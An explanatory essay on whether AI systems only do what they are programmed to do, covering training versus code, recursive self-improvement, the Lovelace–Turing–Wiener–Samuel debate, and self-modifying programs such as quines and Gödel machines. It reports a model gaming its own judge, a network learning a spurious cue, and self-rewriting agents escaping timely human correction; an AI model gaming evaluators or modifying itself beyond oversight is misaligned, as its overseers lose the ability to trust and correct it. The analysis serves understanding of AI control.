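# Why AI Systems Depend on Human Programming, and Whether They Could Write and Modify Their Own Code

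## What people write in an AI system and what training fills in

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that performs tasks people associate with intelligence, such as answering questions, translating text or writing computer programs. Early AI programmers mostly wrote the rules of such software by hand. The builders of today's best-known systems instead write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, which is a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, and another program that adjusts those numbers automatically until the function does well on examples. Whether such a system does only what its programmers told it to do, as people still often say of machines, depends a good deal on which part of the system they mean.

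The question of whether AI systems could write and modify their own code dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a more capable one. Researchers now call the repetition of this process recursive self-improvement. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text, already write software, including some used to build AI. But an AI system has several parts, and changing one can leave the others unchanged.

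### Code, weights and scaffold

Source code is instructions that a person or a machine writes in a programming language for a computer to carry out. Some of the source code in an AI project defines the network by specifying how many layers of arithmetic the input passes through and how wide each layer is. Much of the rest handles training, which automatically adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, so that the network scores better on a chosen objective. The weights determine what the network outputs for a given input. A network with its trained weights is called a model. A language model takes in text, cut into fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Ordinary software then picks one of those tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

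On its own, the model only outputs text. To make it useful for work, developers add a scaffold of prompts (standing instructions), tools, a memory and a control loop. Suppose someone asks for a bug to be fixed. The scaffold passes the bug report to the model, the model outputs a request to open a file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit, the scaffold applies it and runs the tests, and any error message goes back to the model for another try. A model with a scaffold that lets it act in steps like this is called an agent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. They also note that people can inspect and edit the scaffold from outside, and so can the agent. The weights are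 also stored in a file, but a person who opens it finds an enormous table of decimal numbers with no comments.

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, the complete code for building a small chatbot in the style of ChatGPT. In his blog note *nanochat*, Willison (2025) puts the code at around 8,000 lines and the resulting model at about 561 million weights (also known as parameters), or roughly 70,000 weights for every line of code. The settings for vocabulary (65,536 tokens), width (1,280) and depth (20 layers) fix the exact count at 560,988,160. A developer therefore knows the number of weights before training, but not their final values.

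The 8,000 lines don't include PyTorch, the general-purpose library that does the underlying arithmetic, so nanochat depends on much more human-written code than that. But PyTorch multiplies arrays of numbers, contains nothing about dogs, and would work equally well for a model of protein shapes. When Willison gave a nanochat model the prompt "Tell me about dogs", it responded in the first person as a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 dogs. Karpathy did not script this fictional doctor. The persona came from weights that training had fitted to text.

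### Training by hand, with one weight

A model with only one weight is the simplest example of how a number that no one wrote ends up in a program. In the model y = wx, x is the input, y is the output and w is the weight. The training data are a single point, x = 2 and y = 6. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error, which here is (wx − y)². It starts at w = 1, where the model outputs 2 instead of 6 and the loss is 16.

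To know which way to move w, the program calculates the slope of the loss, the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. Calculus gives it as 2x(wx − y). At w = 1 the slope is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so a larger w means a smaller loss. The update rule moves w against the slope, scaled by a step size of 0.05:

new w = w − 0.05 × 2x(wx − y)

The first update gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The slope at 1.8 is 4 × (3.6 − 6) = −9.6, so the second update gives 1.8 + 0.48 = 2.28.

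| Updates so far | w | Model's output for x = 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.988 | 5.976 | 0.0006 |

Each update moves w 40% of the remaining distance to 3. After n updates, w equals 3 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 3 but never reaches it.

The programmer wrote the update rule and supplied the data, but never wrote "3". If someone changes the data point to x = 2, y = 8 and leaves the code alone, w moves toward 4 instead. The code still matters, because with a step size of 0.25 the same program, run on the original data, bounces between w = 1 and w = 5 forever instead of reaching 3.

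The programmer could have typed in the answer here, since 6 divided by 2 is 3, but nobody could do that for nanochat. Its training applies the same kind of rule to all 561 million weights, with a loss that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in about 24 gigabytes of web text. In practice, people have to run the training to find out what weights result.

### What people supply, and where AI now helps

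Training sets the weights, but people make many decisions before and after it. In a typical project, they supply the architecture (the form of the network), data, objective, and computing power, give feedback on the model's answers, write principles for its behaviour, evaluate the model, and decide whether to release it.

Nanochat includes small versions of several of these. By default, its training data starts with web text. Karpathy's recipe, as Willison lists it, continues with 568,000 examples that include conversations, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and finishes with another 21,400. Training takes four hours on eight rented processors, which together cost about $24 an hour, or roughly $100 in total. In larger projects, developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. They write plain-language documents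 about how the model should behave. They test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and then somebody decides whether to release it to the public.

AI systems now help with much of this work. Chen, Wang and Qu classified 340 of their 1,250 papers as being about training in which a system generates data, rewards or other teaching signals for its own weights. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model replaces part of the human feedback by judging answers against a list of principles that people wrote. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) describes agents that run experiments and modify training code. Agents can also try to get more computing out of the same machines. In the benchmark *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), they try to speed up training, or the running of finished models, on a set workload, while an independent check protects the quality of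 the results. The benchmark's existence is evidence that researchers take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't yet show that agents are good at the task.

Evaluation looks like the hardest item to hand over, because everything else depends on it. "Better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a test suite, a human rater or another model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched the correct answers, which the experimenter kept hidden from training, stayed at 0.20.

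In the published research, people mostly still decide whether to release a system. In nearly all the work that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, an automatic signal guides the improvement, while people audit the outcome and control deployment. They add that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their practice, so the survey may well be missing the most advanced cases. They also identify choosing which research problems deserve work as the bottleneck that keeps people involved.

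### Scaffold, weights, successor

An AI system can change itself by changing its scaffold, the software around the model, or by changing the model's weights. An agent changes its scaffold when it rewrites a prompt, adds a tool, stores a lesson in its memory or edits its own control loop, while the weights stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results, works this way. The weights can change when, for instance, a model produces the data or feedback for its own further training.

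An AI system may also help to design or train a successor model. It can do this without changing its own scaffold or weights, by improving the training code, data or chips used to produce the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this production of code and designs for the next generation as the narrowest meaning of recursive self-improvement, and uses the word "self" in a purely structural sense.

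Researchers have mostly worked on changing the scaffold. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 108 published methods by what they mainly update. Of these, 51 update a resource the agent draws on, such as its memory, skills or tools, 43 update the code and workflow that organise its work, and only 14 update the weights. These counts measure research interest, not success, but the preference makes sense. A person can read a changed prompt and undo it, while a lesson absorbed into the weights can influence many more decisions and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is harder to trace and reverse.

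A lot of what is called self-improvement changes none of these targets. When a model rereads its draft and corrects a mistake, the draft improves, but the model and its scaffold stay the same for the next request. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a task-local correction, in contrast to a persistent change, which alters something that later tasks will use. The distinction is easy to miss with coding agents because they work on code and also consist partly of code, but an agent that repairs a customer's program has not modified itself.

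Zhou and colleagues therefore count a coding agent as self-evolving only if a change to it meets four conditions. The change must affect an identifiable part of the agent, it must come from the agent's own coding experience, later work must use it, and that work must go better than it would have without the change. The last condition matters because an agent can store lasting memories without improving. CTIM-Rover, which added memories of earlier tasks to an existing program-repair agent, did no better in tests than the original agent, and its developers thought the memories had probably distracted it.

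The same work can also be classified differently depending on what is being improved. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better algorithms. Zhou and colleagues classify that search as task-solving because it improves the algorithms and not the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu cite AlphaEvolve for discoveries that feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI. These views are compatible because AlphaEvolve's scaffold and weights can stay the same while the process that builds the next model improves.

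### When repeated improvement becomes recursive

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself or its successor make the next round of improvement more effective. The one-weight model shows only repeated optimisation. Every update improves it and every gain carries over to the next round, but the rule that produces the gains never changes, and the gains shrink from 0.8 to 0.48 to 0.288. An early version of the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that he defined it as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve and does not merely raise performance on tasks.

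Some authors set the bar lower. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) asks only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version for further work and improvement. Others look at what the system has the power to edit. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) writes each round as

xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the complete state of the system after t rounds and Impₜ is the mechanism that turns this state into the next one. If people maintain Imp, or it never changes, the process is ordinary self-improvement, however automatic. It becomes recursive when Imp belongs to the state and the system can rewrite it.

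That is a clear line, but a system may well rewrite its improvement mechanism and make it worse. The criteria of Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, are more useful here because they concern results. The survey starts from the point that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and it separates three questions about any claimed advance:

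- Does the changed system do better on its tasks (task gain)?
- Does it keep its abilities over time, and do the gains carry over to other tasks (retention and transfer)?
- Has the procedure that produces the changes itself become better (improver gain)?

Only a gain in the improver itself is distinctively recursive. A system with a fixed improver can keep improving over many rounds, and many useful systems do. To detect a gain in the improver, an experimenter applies the earlier and later versions to the same starting system with the same budget and compares the results.

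The one-weight model can illustrate such a test. Suppose that after a few rounds the program had also revised its own step size, from 0.05 to 0.125. Because w was already rising before the revision, testing whether the revision helped means restarting both versions from w = 1 and giving each one update. The old rule reaches 1.8. The new one gives 1 + 0.125 × 16 = 3, the right answer in one step. That is an improver gain, though a very limited one, because at w = 3 there is nothing left to improve. Showing that gains compound would require repeating this comparison many times and finding that the later improver's advantage grows each time.

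Researchers rarely run this comparison on real systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, of which 26 claim a better improver. Of those 26, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 start an earlier and a later improver from the same place with the same budget. These figures describe what the papers report, and individual entries may be wrong because an AI assistant did much of the initial classification. A second, blind pass covered the improver comparisons. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement remains unproven.

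None of these criteria requires a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. Anyone who claims that such a loop is autonomous then has to specify how much of the work people still do, and at which steps.

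## The argument that machines do only what they are programmed to do

A common argument against worrying about AI is that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, so people control it. The claim that a machine does only what it is programmed to do can mean at least three things: that every step it takes follows from its program and its input, that its makers know what it will do, or that its makers chose every aim it pursues. All three are true of a pocket calculator, which may be why people seldom separate them. A learning system's steps also follow from its program and its input, but its makers may well neither know what it will do nor have chosen every aim it pursues.

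### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. He never completed it. After he lectured on it in Turin in 1840, a military engineer, Luigi Menabrea, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the account into English and added long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. In these notes, published with the translation in 1843, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have quoted these lines against the idea of thinking machines ever since.

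She meant this as a caution against what she saw as a tendency to overrate a new invention and then, in disappointment, undervalue it. Her claim also allows for results that nobody foresaw. Elsewhere in the notes she explains that the engine can solve a problem that nobody has solved before, provided someone knows the series of operations required. She imagined people inventing arbitrary laws for a series and having the engine work out numbers they might never have thought of calculating, although she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

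The person giving the orders has to know the method but not the answer. Lovelace's plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics, is an example. Each new number depends on the earlier ones, so the engine would have used its own results as data. An operator could have followed every step without knowing what number would come out. Lovelace thought the engine could only follow its instructions, but she didn't claim that the operator could foresee the results. The engine would not have learned, because its results would have changed the numbers it worked on but not its method.

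### Turing's answers, 1947 to 1951

Babbage's design kept the instructions on cards, apart from the numbers. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that holds its program in memory as symbols, like any other data. According to *The Universal Turing Machine*, this design already implies that a machine could modify its own program. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism.

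*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) considers whether a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation, and answers Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew of, which she had no reason to think could learn, and that she had not shown learning to be impossible for all machines. He added that if any digital machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed, because it was general-purpose and could have imitated that machine.

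Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he was hasty in working out what to expect and got it wrong. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Later in the paper he mentioned a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

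Neither example weakens the foresight reading much. The wrong guesses were Turing's own fault, and anyone with the text of the Manchester program could have worked through it by hand. His discussion of learning is a more serious challenge. Turing guessed that playing the conversation game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. As a shortcut, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward would make them more likely. Turing had tried this on a simple machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

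Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still predicting its behaviour to some extent. The teacher often knows neither the machine's method nor its answer. In ordinary computing, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing found Lovelace's claim "strange".

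Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones, valid only for a time. He suggested a comparison with the United States Constitution, presumably because Americans can amend it by a procedure that it lays down. Similarly, in a neural network, the rule for updating the weights stays fixed while the weights change. The same holds for programs that rewrite their own instructions, because a fixed program can always simulate one that changes itself.

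In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you".

Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's main answer to Lovelace is his discussion of learning machines, although readers have often taken it to be his remark about surprise. Abramson also argues that Turing meant this discussion as a reply to her and not to the separate objection from mathematical logic. Turing's text supports him. After quoting Hartree, Turing puts off "this whole question" to the section on learning machines, where he returns to Lovelace.

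### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) objected to the common argument that any machine must stay open to human interference because nothing can come out of it that has not been put into it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example was the checkers programs developed at IBM, which could learn and which people could already play against by 1960.

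Wiener describes a simple game-playing program of the time that gives numerical weights to quantities such as mobility and pieces won or lost. It adds up the weighted quantities for every legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically examines the record of past games, finds the weights that fit best with winning, and uses them as it continues to play.

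For example, in a hypothetical position, one move wins a piece but reduces mobility by two points, while another wins nothing but increases mobility by three. If the program gives a piece a weight of 4 and each point of mobility a weight of 0.5, the moves score 4 − 1 = 3 and 1.5, so it takes the piece. If learning raises the mobility weight to 1, the scores become 2 and 3, so it chooses the second move. The instruction to play the highest-scoring move is the same in both cases.

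Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that they escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. This conclusion is overstated, because a programmer who loses to the machine can still switch it off.

Wiener's argument about time is much better. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late, like a driver braking after the car has hit a wall. He also worried that people would give machines the wrong goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points and sacrifice the country's survival if the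 rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. People who use a machine they can't interrupt in time, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put in, except in rare malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he writes, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

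Samuel knew that programs could learn, having watched one learn to beat the people who wrote it. But much of his reply to Wiener misses the point, because Wiener's warning did not depend on machines having a will. The magic in Wiener's stories is dangerous because it grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Samuel said a machine would faithfully carry out its programmer's stated intention, which is exactly what worried Wiener. Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his later comments on Wiener's work, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

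### Testing the three readings

The mechanical reading is true of both the checkers program and today's neural networks. The code, weights, input and any random numbers together determine the output, unless the hardware fails. Turing called hardware failures "errors of functioning" and distinguished them from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine follows its program exactly but produces something false.

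Read mechanically, the claim that machines do only what they are programmed to do is true of all software. A computer virus that wipes someone's disk is doing exactly what it was programmed to do. The mechanical reading therefore can't help anyone tell programs that people control from programs they don't.

Some of the argument's appeal probably comes from the word "program", which suggests a list of orders. In reply to a different objection, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A hand-written payroll program resembles rules of conduct, because someone decided what should happen in each case. The rule that turns a network's weights and input into an output is more like a law of behaviour, because it determines what the network does without anyone having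 decided it.

Programmers can predict some of a program's behaviour without predicting all of it. Samuel could be sure that his program would make legal moves and play to win, but he couldn't have predicted its next move without working through its calculations. He lost to it, which he would not have done if he could have predicted every move. According to an article in Creative Computing (1977), programmers cannot accurately predict what their programs will do. The article describes a program that analyses its own performance, diagnoses its failures and changes itself accordingly. Experimenters have since measured unplanned behaviour in trained networks. To control a system, though, its makers only need to predict harmful behaviour early enough to prevent it. Whether they can depends on how well they have tested the system and whether the conditions of use resemble the tests.

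As for purpose, people chose the checkers program's objective, which was to win, and the quantities it could consider. Nobody ordered it to pass up a piece for mobility, as it does in the invented position after learning. Samuel would call that a subsidiary intention derived from the order to win, and in checkers the label seems fair. But accepting it makes the purpose reading much weaker. If an aim counts as the programmer's whenever it follows from the program by fixed rules, then every aim of every program counts, and the purpose reading adds nothing to the mechanical one. The bottle factory's aim of filling the warehouse is also a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, though the owner never wanted it.

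A trained system can also depart from the objective itself. Halpern, who defends Lovelace in an essay written around 2020 for The American Scholar, describes a network trained to recognise cats in photographs. He says nobody knows which features it uses. Perhaps one pixel in the upper right corner happened to be on in every cat picture it was given, and it learned to check for that. The pixel is hypothetical, but it shows how a network could meet its objective throughout training without learning what its makers intended.

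### From "programmed" to "under control"

People control a machine if they can find out what it is doing and change it in time. Wiener compared a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but no longer signal their position, so the patient cannot stand. An operator with a working off switch has a similar problem if nothing indicates when to press it.

The argument that machines are no cause for alarm because they do only what they are programmed to do seems plausible because it shifts between different senses of that phrase. The premise sounds undeniable because every computer runs its program. But the conclusion requires either that people can foresee what the system will do, so they know when to step in, or that the system does what its programmers intended, so stepping in is less necessary. These conditions have to be established for each system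 separately, and the fact that a system runs a program doesn't establish either.

Halpern, a firm defender of the premise, accepts much of this. In The American Scholar he writes that robots will do exactly what we have told them, "not necessarily what we want them to do". He also grants that enough layers of processing can make a system's response to a given situation impossible to foresee. He argues that if a military robot kills someone, the blame lies with its programmer, or with the commander who sent it somewhere that called for common sense. This is a good argument, and it holds even though the other two readings fail. People can be answerable for something they failed to foresee, as the owner of a badly maintained dam is, but being fully to blame for a disaster does not mean that they were able to stop it.

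At a United States Senate hearing in 1984, senators and officials argued over whether a planned missile defence system would let a computer decide in place of the president. Halpern thinks both sides misdescribed the choice, because the decision would be human whether the president gave orders on the spot or had them programmed beforehand. Designers who decide in advance have time to test and take advice, while an operator who decides at the moment of use can see what is happening but may panic. This is a sensible way to think about hand-written instructions. It works less well for a trained system, because training will have settled how it responds even to situations its makers may never have considered.

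### What the defenders get right

Halpern doubts that surprise is good evidence of thought. An audience gasps when a magician makes an elephant vanish, but it would also gasp if the trick failed and the curtain opened on the elephant still there. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, as Turing nearly admitted when he attributed his own surprises to careless calculations. Defenders of the argument are therefore right that an unexpected output does not prove that a machine has originated anything. But the observer's ignorance is still a problem for controlling the machine. If the person who is supposed to stop it doesn't know what it will do, it hardly helps that a better-informed person would.

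The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix raises a more fundamental objection to Turing's reply, which is that Lovelace wrote about originating something and Turing turned this into a question about surprising someone. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she applies this distinction to move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo whose value no expert had seen. The move made experts rethink the game, a much deeper surprise than finding a mistake in one's arithmetic, but it was still one of the many moves the rules allow.

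In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix calls AlphaGo's move 37 "generative" but denies that it was original. She credits the program with operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. Originality requires creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules and expectations one has been given. She thinks Turing's discussion of learning could have brought out this distinction, but his learning machines would still have had only operational autonomy.

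Delacroix's distinction is a fair defence of Lovelace, and it shows that originality and control are separate questions. AlphaGo did not need creative autonomy to play a move that experts had not anticipated. Delacroix also judged in 2021 that learning machines arguably couldn't interpret shared social expectations. That claim is harder to defend for later language models, which at least produce text that responds to such expectations.

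The defenders' other strong point is that learning is derivative. People supplied the checkers program with the rules, the objective, the list of quantities and the method for adjusting weights, and everything it learned came from those and from the record of games. This is true, but people can supply a starting point without choosing everything that follows from it. The theorems of geometry follow from a short list of axioms, and the people who wrote the axioms neither chose the theorems nor knew most of them. In addition, the material for a modern language model comes mostly from people who didn't build it, including the millions who wrote the web text. A model's behaviour could therefore derive entirely from human beings, but in large part from people who have no control over it.

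### Genes and upbringing

The objection that machines cannot be original because their work is derivative may be too broad, since it could also rule out originality in people. Nobody chooses their genes or early teachers, and Turing asked who could be certain that their original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

Samuel anticipated the comparison and wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. He evidently expected readers to reject both options. But many philosophers hold a third view, that people have wills even though everything they do results from a chain of earlier causes. The quoted passages contain no argument against that view.

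Delacroix offers the defenders a better answer. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, she says that the norms people grow up with shape them, but that people can still set off events that change their own attitudes and aspirations. This difference depends on what people can do, regardless of where they came from. A machine with the same ability would therefore also count as originating things, even though people had built and trained it. The comparison with people thus refutes the claim that nothing programmed could ever be original, but it doesn't show that any existing machine is original.

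The comparison with children weakens the argument for calm about control, because parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing but do not control the adult. Wiener made a harsher comparison, with slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together. Both comparisons leave out powers that developers have over software and no parent has over a child. Developers can copy a model, run it a thousand times on the same input, change its weights, or delete it. They keep these powers only while they hold the weights, run the machines, and notice in time that something is wrong.

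## What mathematics proves about programs that change themselves

Turing saw that a program stored in the same memory as its data can overwrite its own instructions as easily as it overwrites the data. Mathematicians have proved much about how far this ability extends and how well anyone can check its results in advance.

### A program that contains its own text

To change itself deliberately, a program needs access to its own text. In practice it can usually open the file that contains it. It can also manage without the file, which is more surprising, because a program that stored a full copy of itself would seem to need a copy inside the copy, and so on forever. This line in the programming language Python avoids the problem:

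`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half stores a template, `s=%r;print(s%%s)`, under the name s. The second half, `print(s%s)`, inserts the template into itself and prints the result. To do this, Python replaces `%r` with the template in quotation marks and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output therefore starts with `s=`, continues with the quoted template, and ends with `;print(s%s)`, so it matches the original line exactly. The program avoids endless nesting by using the same text twice, as the template and as the text inserted into it.

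Programmers call a program like this a quine. With a counter added, it prints a changed version of itself:

`n=0;s='n=%d;s=%r;print(s%%(n+1,s))';print(s%(n+1,s))`

This prints the same line with n=1 in place of n=0. Anyone who runs the output gets a line with n=2, and so on.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick doesn't depend on any particular language. In the form of his recursion theorem that Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use, every program has a number, and φₑ stands for whatever program number e computes. If f is any computable rule that turns each program number into another, then there is some e for which

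φₑ = φ_f(e)

In other words, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If f turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, the theorem guarantees that some program prints its own text. Such a program is called a quine. If f instead produces a program that counts the letters in the original's text or writes an edited version of it, the theorem guarantees a program that does the same with its own text. This gives a program access to its text, but it doesn't help the program choose a good change.

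### Why self-modification adds no computing power

An interpreter is a program that carries out another program, which it receives as data. In a toy language, a program might consist of three instructions:

1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Replace instruction 1 with "double the total".
3. Go back to instruction 1.

The total starts at 3 and becomes 4, then 8, then 16. The interpreter keeps the three instructions and the total in a table, looks up the current instruction, carries it out and moves on. When it reaches instruction 2, it changes a row of the table, but the interpreter's own code never changes.

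Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version of this. The table can hold a system's problem solver, memory, training code, evaluator, the component that proposes improvements, and even another interpreter. If a computer can carry out each step, one fixed machine can simulate the whole history, however many revisions it contains. Self-revision therefore never lets a system solve a kind of problem that no fixed program can solve. The standard example is the halting problem, which involves determining whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

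That result concerns what a system can compute given unlimited time, and it does not limit improvement in practice. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table. There is no limit to how many questions it can come to answer quickly, although a slower program could already have answered them all. An agent can also gain ability from outside information. If it forwards questions to a better-informed teacher, it can answer more of them without any change to its code, so a gain in ability is not by itself evidence of better code.

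The equivalence also means that a self-modifying system only follows its program, in the mechanical sense that its original program and input determine every step. This is true even if the system has replaced every line its programmers wrote, because the original program and all the input since determined each replacement, and the interpreter underneath stayed the same.

### The Gödel machine

A program that can rewrite anything needs a way to decide which rewrites to make. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed that the program make a rewrite only after proving that it is worth making. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

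The machine starts with two pieces of software that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole system. It works from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as given. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- what the memory contained at the start, including the program itself
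- what the designers assume about the environment
- the rewards and costs of events and actions, and the utility function, a formula that typically adds up the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

The machine can contain a description of itself for much the same reason that a quine can. The proof searcher then runs many short programs that try to write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording an observation of the machine's memory, so an invalid line cannot get in. They can also propose a replacement program. The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of theorem, which says that at a stated time t

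utility of switching to the replacement > utility of not switching

When it finds one, the machine checks that time t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the replacement program. That program may overwrite everything, even the proof searcher, except a few hardware-reserved items such as the clock.

Schmidhuber proves that each such switch is "globally optimal" in the sense that it has higher expected utility than continuing to search, even counting every better replacement that the machine might find later. Suppose the machine has found a replacement worth 100 units of expected reward. Further search might turn up one worth 120, but it takes time and may fail, so continuing is worth only 95 on average. The machine switches once it proves that 100 is greater than 95. If continuing were worth 105, it would keep searching.

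A switch is therefore optimal if it is better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the current searcher, even if the replacement is not the best possible program. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its guarantee applies to the real world only if they are also true. A machine with consistent but false axioms about its environment could prove that a disastrous change is beneficial.

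The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one. It may even delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, as a waste of time if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever.

### Why nobody can usefully run one

A short proof may be enough to justify a small edit that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. There is no need to calculate the exact utility of making or skipping the edit. Most changes that developers care about are harder to justify. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the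 task and how the underlying model was trained. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to noisy measurements, which are usually the only evidence of how well a learning system performs.

Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability and proving statements about expected reward. This makes proofs possible again, but somebody has to supply the starting probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that these probabilities are arbitrary, so an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. For example, nobody has a list of true axioms that describes how millions of users will react to a chatbot.

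The search would also take too long. The initial proof searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a starting probability, which falls steeply with a program's length. If the language has 10 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher may run for about 10²³ steps before the program finishes, which would take about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber can still call the searcher optimal in a technical sense, because the factor of 10²⁰ stays the same however hard the problem gets. He hopes the machine will speed up its own searcher, but the initial searcher would have to find the first speed-up.

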